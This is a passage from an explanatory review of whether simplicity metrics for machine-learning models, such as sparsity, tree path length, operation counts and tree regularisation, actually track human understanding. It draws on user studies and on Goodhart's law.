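# Do simplicity metrics for machine-learning models track human understanding?

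## Simplicity as a stand-in for understanding

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. It takes inputs, such as an apartment's size and number of bathrooms, and returns a prediction, such as the sale price. Interpretability research tries to make such models understandable to the people who use, check or regulate them. Understanding is hard to measure, and researchers often report a simplicity metric instead. This is a number they can compute from the model without involving people, such as how many features (input variables) it uses, how many rules it contains, or how many units of a neural network are active at once. The metric serves as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for understanding.

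Simplicity metrics appeal to researchers largely because they are easier to use than tests of human understanding. Testing whether people understand a model requires participants, a task they can do, money, and often approval from an ethics board. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) concede that this may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. Counting a model's rules takes a line of code. A training procedure can also penalise extra rules at every step, but nobody can consult a panel of users that often. Researchers therefore report the rule count and use algorithms that optimise it.

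Few papers on explainable AI test their methods with people, though the exact share is hard to measure. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of papers and preprints and found 18,254 on explainability. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. That figure is probably too low, since the search would miss a user study mentioned only in a paper's body, but the team notes that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%. They cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five tested with real users, which is much higher but still low for a field whose central claim is about people. Suh and colleagues list several reasons for the missing tests, including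 the claim that a method is explainable by design and therefore needs no human experiment.

The same reasoning appears in current work on neural networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few units can be active at a time. As evidence that the model is interpretable, the paper reports a score of 0.866, compared with 0.667 for a model of the same width without the restriction. A second language model produces the score by writing a description of a unit, then using that description to predict which of 20 held-out text samples activate the unit. No person takes part in the scoring, although the paper cites earlier work in which such scores agreed closely with human assessments.

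### Models meant to be read

An interpretable-by-design model is supposed to be readable in its own form. The simplest kind is the sparse linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, with most weights set to zero. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used one to predict apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. It adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so the predicted price of a 925-square-foot apartment with one bathroom is $1,015,000. The model uses only two of the eight features describing each apartment, so its sparsity (the number of non-zero weights, also written as L0) is two.

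A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, with one answer for each route through them. For the same apartments, the first question might be whether there is more than one bathroom and, if there isn't, the second might be whether the floor area exceeds 800 square feet. This tree has three end points, or leaves, so it divides the space of possible apartments into three regions, each with a single price.

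Rules can also form an ordered list, which the reader follows down to the first line that applies. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reprints a seven-line list that gives the one-year risk of stroke for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. An algorithm learned the list from the records of 12,586 patients. The top line assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body), and the bottom line assigns 8.7% to everyone not covered by an earlier line. A rule set, or decision set, has no order, so the reader scans for the line whose condition holds. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses rule sets about the food preferences of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. One line recommends dairy or vegetables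 if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

An additive model replaces the fixed weights of a linear model with curves. Each feature contributes an amount that one can read off its own graph, and the prediction is the sum; some versions add terms for pairs of features. In symbols, with *g* as a function that puts the expected outcome on a suitable scale:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

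Murdoch and colleagues recount the best-known success of the approach. Researchers fitted a model of this form to 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 features each, looked at the separate terms, and saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had received aggressive care that reduced their mortality. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given those patients low priority. The example strongly supports using models that people can read, but it gives little support for judging a model by how many parts it has. This model had 46 curves, which is not a small number, and the researchers caught the error because each term had a meaning they could check against what doctors know.

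For a model that nobody can read, such as a large neural network, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the model's output after training. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that would most change the prediction if altered. Another method fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around a single input. The network keeps its full accuracy, but the explanation may misrepresent it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that moving one pixel can yield a very different saliency map, and warns that people who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce misleading but plausible ones.

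Murdoch and colleagues call the match between an interpretation and what the model has learned its descriptive accuracy. A short rule list has this almost automatically, because the reader is looking at the model itself. The reader may still misunderstand the rules, and the number of rules matters here only if shorter models really are easier for people to use. A count is also of little help with a post-hoc explanation, since an explanation of a huge network that uses only three features scores well on sparsity whether or not it is true.

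### Simulatability

Lipton's account of simulatability is the most influential attempt to connect a model's size with understanding. He suggests that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In his more practical version, a person should be able to use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. This fits the common view that a linear model with few non-zero weights is easier to interpret than one with many.

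Lipton points out that the definition covers two quantities, the size of the whole model and the work of a single prediction. In a linear model they are the same, because every prediction uses every non-zero weight. In a decision tree, size can grow much faster than the work of a prediction. A balanced tree that is ten questions deep has 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes (questions and leaves together), but each prediction takes only ten answers. A doctor following the tree for one patient needs those ten answers, while an auditor checking whether the tree ever treats two groups differently may need all 1,024 leaves. The number of leaves measures the tree's size, and the average path length, the mean number of questions answered per input, measures the work of a prediction. Lage and colleagues remark that nobody would find a 5,000-node tree as interpretable as a 5-node one, but that it is unclear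 whether designers should work harder on reducing the number of nodes or on shortening the paths.

Lipton argues from the limits of human cognition that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, although much of the field describes them that way. The "reasonable" time for a person to work through a model's calculations is subjective, but only within a few orders of magnitude, and any model class can grow past the limit. A linear model with very many features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. The argument rests on definitions rather than experiments, and it does not establish where the limit lies. It does show that using a decision tree does not guarantee that people will understand the result.

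Counting also misses what Lipton calls decomposability, the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense by itself. A model with three features fails this requirement if each feature is an opaque product of heavy preprocessing. A weight's meaning can also depend on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Dropping features to reduce the count can therefore change what the remaining weights appear to mean.

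How easily people understand a model also depends on what they already know, which a number computed from the model alone doesn't account for. Lage and colleagues illustrate this with the string CIAFBINSA, nine letters that are hard to remember unless the reader recognizes the names of three American agencies. Psychologists call each of these names a cognitive chunk, a combination of simple terms that a person can hold in mind as one concept. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the same point about medicine, where a clinician may group autism and ADHD into the single idea of developmental disorders, while a layperson would treat them as two separate ideas.

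### Levels of evaluation and human tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations of interpretability by how closely they match real use. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the actual job. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors or learn something new. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the job. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as sparsity, instead of human participants.

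Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluation without people, but consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models or the penalty. If studies have shown that sparser models of some type are easier to use, then a new algorithm that finds sparser ones at the same accuracy is an improvement, and its inventors need not repeat the studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow for methods that are still immature and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. The papers without user studies in the count by Suh and colleagues may therefore still be sound, provided that they can cite earlier studies that cover their metric, their type of model and the job that people will do with it. This makes it important to know whether those earlier studies exist and what they found.

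They also differ in what they ask people to do, and the apartment model makes the differences concrete.

In simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the right answer is the model's prediction of $1,015,000, even if the apartment sold for a different price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues score the task by the absolute difference between the participant's guess and the model's prediction.

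Counterfactual simulation means working out how a model's output changes when its input does, for example that adding a second bathroom raises the prediction by $350,000. Researchers use the term for several related tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim have people say what would need to change for the model to give a desired output. Lage and colleagues change one observation about an alien and ask people whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about a text, a predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question, once without an explanation of the original answer and once with it. Any gain in accuracy with the explanation measures its contribution.

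Verification is an easier task, in which the participant sees a proposed model output, such as $1,015,000, and says whether it agrees with the formula.

Error detection means noticing that the model is wrong and correcting for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at about $1.5 million. That is too high, because the model ignores the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Since the invented apartment had no true price, the team measured how far people's own estimates deviated from the model's. Someone could do the arithmetic perfectly in the three preceding tasks and still fail this one, because nothing in the formula shows that the apartment is unusual.

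In a rating task, people give their opinion of an explanation. For example, participants in the study by Lage and colleagues rated each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use) before learning whether their answer was correct. The researchers also recorded accuracy and response time so they could compare the ratings with performance.

### Goodhart's law

Even a metric that is a good proxy to begin with can become a worse one once people optimise it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that monetary quantities with a stable relation to inflation tended to lose that relation after central banks adopted them as targets. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, quote the popular wording of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They add that deep learning makes a measure the target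 by definition, because training a network means lowering a cost function. When that function includes a penalty for each rule or each active unit, the simplicity metric is part of the target, and a larger penalty puts more optimisation pressure on it. Designers add to this pressure when they use the metric to choose among finished models, as do reviewers when they favour papers with lower counts.

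Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the relation between a proxy and a goal can break down. Their own examples include wind speeds and school tests; with invented examples from interpretability, the four are these:

- Regressional: choosing the top scorer on an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and goal, so that the shortest of a hundred candidate rule lists will tend to be harder to follow than its length suggests.
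- Extremal: optimisation carries the metric outside the range in which anyone observed the relation, as when people find ten rules easier than forty but can make nothing of a single rule that lumps together cases they would never think of as alike.
- Causal: the designer intervenes on a metric that went along with the goal without producing it, as when easy problems yield both short trees and well-informed users, and someone prunes the tree for a hard problem in the hope of the same result.
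- Adversarial: another party with its own aims exploits the metric, as when a vendor who faces a limit of five features folds thirty of them into one "risk index" and counts it as one.

The causal variant is easy to overlook because the metric can predict the goal well until someone intervenes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language models. If informative answers are both longer and better, length predicts quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers of the same quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional failures as seemingly the easiest to beat, since a statistician can discount a high score in advance, while extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they involve a sharp change in behaviour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the damage done by selection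 also depends on the distribution of the gap between metric and goal.

### Three claims about a metric

When someone says that a simplicity metric "tracks" understanding, the statement can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that simplicity tracks understanding may be a claim about correlation: among existing models, people better understand those that score as simpler. A researcher can support this by observation alone, counting the rules in a collection of models and comparing the counts with how well people understand each model. Such a correlation would help a buyer who must choose between two finished products and has no time to test either. A designer could not use it to predict the effect of deleting half of a model's rules, because the shorter models may have come from easier problems or more careful teams.

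The designer needs to know that changing the metric causes understanding to change. To establish this, a researcher has to alter the count while holding the rest fixed, and assign people to the versions at random. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability is a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. An experimenter can instead set factors such as the number of features and measure outcomes such as simulation or error detection, and one factor may affect different outcomes in different ways. In their main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied, so the presentation must account for any systematic difference in behaviour. Such a causal claim applies only to the task tested. Evidence that fewer features help people simulate the model does not show that fewer features help them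 catch its mistakes.

The remaining claim is that the link between a simplicity metric and understanding holds when models are optimised for the metric. Even a well-run randomised experiment can leave this untested, depending on where its models came from. Lage and colleagues wrote their rule sets by hand, in imitation of learned ones, so that they could control each kind of complexity separately. That is good practice for isolating a cause, but it means their participants never saw a rule set that an algorithm had optimised for the lowest possible count, which might contain odd groupings or overloaded conditions. To test the claim, a researcher would have to train models under increasing pressure on the metric, give them to people, and measure whether people's performance keeps improving as the count falls. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues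 that a related measure, the automated score for descriptions of a network's units, is already a clean example of Goodhart's law, because optimising it favours broad descriptions that fit many units equally well. However, the paper's main figure, an 82.1% rate of such collisions, comes from labels that human experts wrote, so its conclusion about optimisation is an inference that still needs its own experiment.

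## How the simplicity metrics are computed

Before testing any of these claims, a researcher has to choose a simplicity metric, and most kinds of model have several. Different metrics can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Some also depend on more than the model itself, such as the units of the data or the mix of cases the model is used on.

### Coefficients in linear models

A linear model with *p* features makes the prediction

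ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ

and its sparsity, leaving aside the constant w₀, is

‖w‖₀ = number of features *j* with wⱼ ≠ 0

The reason for counting non-zero weights is simulatability. A reader who works out a prediction by hand needs one multiplication and one addition for each non-zero weight, and can skip the rest. The count needs a cutoff because numerical software often returns a tiny weight instead of exactly zero. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark study, treats any weight with an absolute value below 10⁻⁶ as zero.

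Minimising the count directly is hard. Thirty features allow more than a billion subsets. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the error, and the count gives it no direction to follow: it stays constant while a weight shrinks, then drops by one when the weight reaches zero. The usual way round this is the L1 penalty, which replaces the count with the sum of the weights' sizes:

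minimise Σₙ (yₙ − ŷₙ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

Statisticians call this method LASSO, and the number λ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty produces exact zeros because its pull on a weight stays the same however small the weight becomes. The older L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights and few zeros. When the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, LASSO takes the same amount off the size of every weight and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.5, weights of 5, 2 and 0.3 become 4.5, 1.5 and 0.

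The L1 sum only approximates the count. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum as weights of 1, 1 and 1, but the first model uses one feature and the second uses three. The sum also depends on the units. In the apartment model, $1,000 per square foot equals about $10,764 per square metre, so switching to metric units multiplies the penalty on that weight by more than ten without changing any predictions. Analysts usually put the features on a common scale first to avoid this.

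The count of non-zero weights has a similar weakness, which rescaling doesn't fix. Billa and colleagues, like most analysts, turn each categorical feature into a set of yes-or-no columns, one per category. A "neighbourhood" feature with twelve values could then add as many as twelve to the count, although a reader may well think of it as a single feature.

### Leaves, depth and path length in trees

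A tree of yes-or-no questions with *L* leaves has *L* regions, *L* − 1 questions and 2*L* − 1 nodes in total, so ranking such trees by leaf count or by node count gives the same order. Depth is the number of questions on the longest route from the top of the tree to a leaf.

Average path length needs a dataset as well as a tree. If d(xₙ) is the number of questions that input xₙ passes through, then over *N* inputs

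APL = (1/N) Σₙ d(xₙ) = Σₗ pₗ dₗ

where pₗ is the share of inputs that end at leaf *l* and dₗ is that leaf's depth. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, prefer this to the number of nodes because it is exactly the number of true-or-false checks that a person makes for an average prediction. They object that a node count might penalise an accurate tree that settles most cases quickly and needs longer logic only for a few outliers.

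Two trees with eight leaves each show how much the choice matters. The balanced tree asks three questions about every input. The chain-shaped tree sends half of the remaining inputs to a leaf at each question, until the seventh question divides the last 1/64 of them between two leaves. Its average path length is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + 5/32 + 6/64 + 7/128 + 7/128 = 127/64 ≈ 1.98

| Metric | Balanced tree | Chain-shaped tree |
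|---|---|---|
| Leaves (regions) | 8 | 8 |
| Nodes | 15 | 15 |
| Depth | 3 | 7 |
| Average path length, half of the inputs leaving at each question | 3 | 1.98 |
| Average path length, inputs spread evenly over the leaves | 3 | 4.38 |

The two trees have the same number of regions. The balanced tree is shallower but the chain has a shorter average path, so a researcher could defend either as the simpler model. The right choice depends on who will use the tree. The chain takes about a third less work for someone who handles mostly ordinary cases, but someone who handles only the unusual ones may have to answer seven questions each time. In medicine, those unusual cases could be the sickest patients.

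The last row of the table describes the same two trees with a different mix of inputs. If each leaf receives an eighth of the cases, the chain's average path length rises to 4.38, and it scores worse than the balanced tree on this metric too. A hospital's tree could therefore become "more complex" from one year to the next because the mix of patients changed, even if nobody edited the tree.

Path length can also overstate how much a person needs to know to see why a model made a prediction. *No silver bullet* defines an explanation of a single prediction as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, but would not if any value were removed. A path through a tree may include more features than such a set. Suppose a tree first checks whether an apartment has more than one bathroom, then checks on both branches whether it exceeds 1,500 square feet, and labels every apartment above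 that size "expensive". The number of bathrooms may affect the label for smaller apartments, but for a larger one the path length is two even though floor area alone guarantees the label.

### Rules, terms and overlap

Joining the answers along the route to each leaf with "and" turns a decision tree into a set of rules, one for each leaf. The two obvious metrics are the number of rules and the number of conditions in each rule. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, describe the number of rules as the number of sentences a person must read, and the number of conditions in a rule as the complexity of the sentence.

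Each tree in the table becomes eight rules. The balanced tree's rules have 24 conditions in total and the chain's have 35, so by total length the chain is now more complex. But if the chain is written as an ordered list, "else" replaces the repeated conditions and the same function needs only seven, so its length depends on the notation.

An unordered decision set raises a further problem, because two of its rules may apply to the same input. One rule might label apartments with more than one bathroom "expensive" and another label those under 800 square feet "cheap". An apartment with two bathrooms and 700 square feet satisfies both. A simple measure of this overlap is the number of inputs in the data that two rules both cover, added up over every pair of rules:

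overlap = Σ over pairs i < j of |cover(rᵢ) ∩ cover(rⱼ)|

where cover(r) is the set of inputs that satisfy rule *r*. The rationale is that without overlap a reader can stop at the first rule that fits. With overlap, the reader has to check the remaining rules and know how the model resolves conflicts. The rules from a single tree never overlap, since each input reaches exactly one leaf. In a rule list the order decides.

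Liu and colleagues show how a designer can turn these counts into a hard limit. Their starting point is a tree ensemble, which adds up the predictions of many trees. To predict household income from a large American social survey, they use an ensemble of 500 trees, each six questions deep, which amounts to 32,000 rules. Their method selects a few of those rules, and can cut them short, subject to a budget:

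Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ ≤ K

Here zᵢ is 1 if the model keeps rule *i* and 0 if it does not, aᵢ is the weight of the rule, and K is the limit on the total weight of the kept rules. If every weight is 1, K limits the number of rules. If the weight is the number of conditions in the rule, K limits total length, which favours short rules. If the weight is the number of distinct features, "age over 30 and age under 60" counts as one instead of two.

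With ten rules, the extracted model explains 50% of the variation in income on new data, compared with 55% for the full ensemble and 28% for a single tree with four leaves. Hardly anyone would dispute that ten rules are easier to read than 32,000, but it is less clear whether they are as easy to use as ten rules in a decision list. The extracted rules can overlap, and the prediction is the weighted sum of all those that apply, so the reader has to find every matching rule and then do arithmetic. The number and length of the rules don't measure that work.

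The method counts rules exactly, whereas older methods apply an L1 penalty to the rules' weights. Exact counting takes more computation. An ensemble of 1,000 trees, each three questions deep, already involves about 10,000 yes-or-no decisions about what to keep. General-purpose optimisation software struggles at that size, so Liu and colleagues had to write a specialised algorithm.

### Counting operations

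Coefficients, leaves and rules are different units, so counts of them can't be used to compare a linear model with a tree. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) proposes the runtime operation count, the number of elementary steps a computer performs to run the model on one input. The researchers mean it as a proxy for the work a person would do in their head or on a calculator, and they tested it in a study with 1,000 participants.

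To obtain the count, they rewrote the prediction code of a standard software library in plain Python for decision trees, logistic regression (a linear model whose output becomes a probability) and neural networks. They then attached a tracer that recorded each arithmetic and each true-or-false operation as the code ran. In a tree, every question costs three operations: one to fetch a value from memory, one to check whether the current node is a leaf, and one to make the comparison. Their example is a tree in which one input reaches a leaf at depth 5 after 17 operations and another reaches a leaf at depth 10 after 32. Both totals fit the formula

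operations = 3 × depth of the leaf + 2

with the extra two presumably spent at the leaf itself. By this formula, the balanced tree from the table takes 11 operations for every input. The chain takes between 5 and 23, with an average of just under 8. For trees the operation count is therefore path length in other units, and it ranks the two trees as path length does. It adds something new only when the comparison crosses model types.

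The operation count assumes that all operations are equal. This matters because comparing a number with a threshold and multiplying −218 by 0.2 each count as one operation, though most people find the comparison much easier. The operation count can also differ from sparsity. On the worksheet that Slack and colleagues gave people for one logistic regression, a feature with a displayed weight of 0 still has its own line to fill in, which a metric based on non-zero weights would ignore.

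### Tree regularisation

The metrics so far apply to models that people can read. A neural network has no leaves or paths, and a count of its weights says little about how complicated its decisions are. Wu and colleagues get round this by measuring a decision tree that imitates the network, and then training the network so that a small tree can imitate it. They call the method tree regularisation. It works as follows:

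1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, rather than to the true outcomes, and prune branches that make no difference on other data.
2. Measure the tree's average path length over the inputs. Call it Ω(θ), where θ stands for all the weights of the network.
3. Train a second, much smaller network to estimate Ω(θ) directly from θ. Call the estimate Ω̂(θ).
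4. Add the estimate to the quantity that training minimises, and adjust the original network's weights to lower the total:

minimise Σₙ loss(yₙ, f(xₙ; θ)) + λ Ω̂(θ)

The process repeats as the network changes. Here f(xₙ; θ) is the network's prediction for input xₙ, and the loss measures how far that prediction is from the true outcome yₙ.

The third step is necessary because fitting a tree is not a smooth operation. A slight change in the network's weights usually leaves its yes-or-no predictions alone, so the tree stays the same, and then one further change can reorganise it. Gradient descent cannot use a quantity that behaves in this way. The small network gives a smooth estimate instead. Its training examples are pairs of weight settings and true path lengths, and its own weights, ξ, minimise the squared error:

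Σⱼ (Ω(θⱼ) − Ω̂(θⱼ; ξ))² + ε‖ξ‖²

The last term keeps ξ small. Most of the pairs come from settings that the main network recently passed through. A setting can consist of thousands of numbers, so these recent settings are too few by themselves, and Wu and colleagues add random settings and fresh starts.

The penalty therefore measures human understanding only indirectly. Gradient descent lowers an estimate of the path length of a tree that approximates the network, and path length is itself a proxy for how easily a person could simulate the tree. If the estimate, the tree or the proxy is inaccurate, the penalty can fall without the network becoming easier to understand.

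Tree regularisation works well as a way of getting short trees. In a toy problem with a curved boundary between two classes, strong L1 or L2 penalties on the network's weights flattened the boundary into a straight line that fitted badly. Tree regularisation produced a step-shaped boundary that a short tree could describe and that still predicted well. Wu and colleagues also trained networks on hourly records from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. At average path lengths of 2 to 10, AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher with tree regularisation than with the L1 and L2 penalties.

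They describe trees with path lengths of up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. That threshold seems generous, and they support it with clinicians' opinions rather than scores on a simulation task. A sepsis specialist found the mechanical ventilation tree's reliance on measures of breathing sensible. He was puzzled by the tree for deaths in hospital, which gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one.

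### How faithful the trees are

A short tree is a useful account of the network only if the two agree. Wu and colleagues measure this as fidelity, the share of test cases in which both make the same prediction. Fidelity ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across eleven tasks in medicine and speech recognition and one artificial task. It was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital among the sepsis patients, where the tree and the network disagreed in nearly one case in five.

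Fidelity can also make a tree look better than it is when one outcome is rare. If a network predicts survival for 90% of patients, a tree with no questions that always predicts survival has a fidelity of 0.90. Readers would need that baseline next to each fidelity figure to interpret it fairly.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that perfect fidelity would be undesirable because the network should be free to use more complicated logic on cases that a small tree handles badly. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, but it means that the tree is most likely to fail as an explanation of the network on difficult cases, where a clinician may most want one. Running both models would show where they disagree, but the clinician would still have no simple explanation of the network's answer in those cases.

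### A separate tree for each group

Sometimes no single small decision tree can imitate an accurate network. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets experts divide the inputs into familiar groups, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and fits a separate tree to each. In this paper, a "region" is one of these groups and has a whole tree of its own, whereas a region of an ordinary decision tree is a single leaf.

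The obvious penalty is the sum of the groups' average path lengths. Suppose that one group has an average path length of 2 and another has 8. Training can lower the sum by 2 if it simplifies the difficult group from 8 to 6, or if it reduces the easy group to 0, which means giving everyone in it the same prediction. The second option often loses less accuracy. The penalty failed in the experiments because easy groups collapsed to a single prediction while difficult ones stayed complicated. The metric improved even though the model had become useless for people in the easy groups.

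Wu and colleagues replaced the sum with the maximum:

Ω = max over groups r of APL(Xᵣ, f)

where Xᵣ is the data for group *r*. In the example the penalty is now 8, and only a simpler tree for the difficult group can lower it. (The paper labels this an L0 penalty. In standard notation the maximum is L∞, and L0 would count the groups whose path length is not zero.)

Penalizing only the group with the largest path length caused a different problem. Two groups could take turns growing and shrinking, and training took around 900 passes through the data, nine times as many as with other penalties. A function called SparseMax fixed this by turning the path lengths into weights that add up to one, with a weight of exactly zero for the simpler groups. For path lengths of 8, 7.6 and 2, the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the penalty applies only to the two difficult groups.

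On a small artificial dataset made of five rectangles, a network with no penalty had a test accuracy of 83.0% and an average path length of 17.9. A penalty based on one tree for all the data cut the path length to 6.3, with 84.5% accuracy. Using a separate tree for each group of data gave 93.1% accuracy and a path length of 8.2. The model with separate trees was much more accurate than the one with a single tree, despite a slightly worse simplicity score, but the grouping also gave the method information about the data that the single tree lacked.

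Dividing the inputs did not make the trees clearly more faithful. Wu and colleagues report fidelities between 0.876 and 0.910 for the regional version on six datasets, which is within the range for single trees, though the tasks are not all the same. Dividing the inputs also creates more to read, since a hospital with five outcomes and five types of care unit would have 25 trees. Average path length does not reflect this, because each patient still passes through only one tree per outcome.

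The regional work also showed how unstable the measurement could be. The 2017 paper calls the training procedure robust and reports that, under a strong penalty, seven of ten runs on an artificial task ended with exactly the same tree. In the later paper, Wu and colleagues write that even with a single tree, the accuracy of the estimated path length was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different places. Part of the problem was that the tree-fitting software considered a random selection of features at each question, so the same network could receive different path lengths on different runs. Fixing the random seed cut the average squared error of the estimates from 0.116 to 0.024. In a separate comparison, adding artificial weight settings, made by blending recent ones, cut it from 0.069 to 0.015. Fixing the seed makes the path length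 repeatable, but it doesn't make the resulting tree describe the network any better than trees from other seeds would.

### The counts in current practice

Billa and colleagues compare 16 methods that the field regards as interpretable on 216 real datasets, in more than 700,000 training runs. They acknowledge that interpretability partly depends on human judgement, but consider human evaluations "nearly impossible to standardize" across different kinds of model. They therefore count non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees, and compare these counts only between models of the same family.

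The restriction is sensible because coefficients and nodes have no common scale. Among the linear models, LASSO used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Adding squares and products of the features to LASSO improved its accuracy but markedly increased the number of terms. The researchers also compared ordinary decision trees, which are built greedily one question at a time, with trees from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree. The GOSDT trees had significantly fewer nodes and only slightly lower accuracy, but they took roughly a hundred times as long to train.

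Billa and colleagues conclude that the GOSDT trees are more compact and therefore easier to interpret. They measured compactness, but the benchmark has no data to support the assumption that node count tracks understanding. The balanced and chain-shaped trees show that two trees with 15 nodes each can take a reader quite different amounts of work. GOSDT is also designed to find sparse trees, so its good result on a measure of sparsity is unsurprising. Size shaped the ordinary trees too, since the researchers limited them to a depth of six on the grounds that deeper ones would be hard to interpret.

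The benchmark is good evidence of how much accuracy smaller models lose and how much computing time they need. The benchmark paper also describes the counts as consistent bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model, but it did not measure that effort.

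## Are smaller models easier to predict?

To test whether smaller models take less effort, simulation experiments record how long people need to work out a model's output and how often they are right. People are generally faster with smaller models. There is less evidence that they are also more accurate, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted the output of linear models more accurately with two features than with eight. In nearly all of these experiments, even the larger models were small, often with no more than about ten rules or leaves.

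### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Slack and colleagues compared three kinds of model, using operation count as their simplicity metric. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. For each model, participants worked out the yes-or-no output for one input, then said what the output would be after a small change to one of the input's numbers. The team recruited 1,000 people and analysed responses from the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

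The models came from four artificial datasets with two, three or five features. These datasets were simple enough for every model to classify all the test cases correctly, so the three kinds of model gave the same answers on those cases but reached them in different ways.

| Model | Original input correct | Altered input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
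| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, so these scores overstate how many people worked out the answers. If everyone who could not work out the answer for the original input guessed, about 54% of people worked it out for the tree, 27% for the logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. None of the models had more than five features, and the network had a single hidden layer of three units. The tree's lead over the other two was statistically clear on both questions. Slack and colleagues found no evidence that logistic regression was easier than the neural network on the original input, but it was easier on the altered one.

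People took longer as the operation count rose, whichever model they were using. Their accuracy fell with the operation count only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues state more broadly in the abstract that accuracy decreases as operations increase, but accuracy showed no clear trend within logistic regression or neural networks. They suggest that the range of counts for those two may have been too narrow to show one. Pooling all three kinds of model would produce a trend more easily, because the neural networks had high counts and low accuracy, but that trend would partly reflect differences between the kinds of model.

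The task also differed by model type. Participants read the tree as a diagram and compared numbers with thresholds. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet of decimal multiplications that ended with an exponential, which they could type into a search engine. Some people spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model above 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large in their study, so they could not tell whether size or type caused the difficulty.

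Even the result for trees is closer to a correlation than proof of cause. The operation count varied between inputs to the same tree, but it also tended to rise with the number of features in the dataset. The team pooled all the trees and inputs when looking for a trend, so they did not separate the effect of longer paths from that of more features.

### Path length and leaf count in trees

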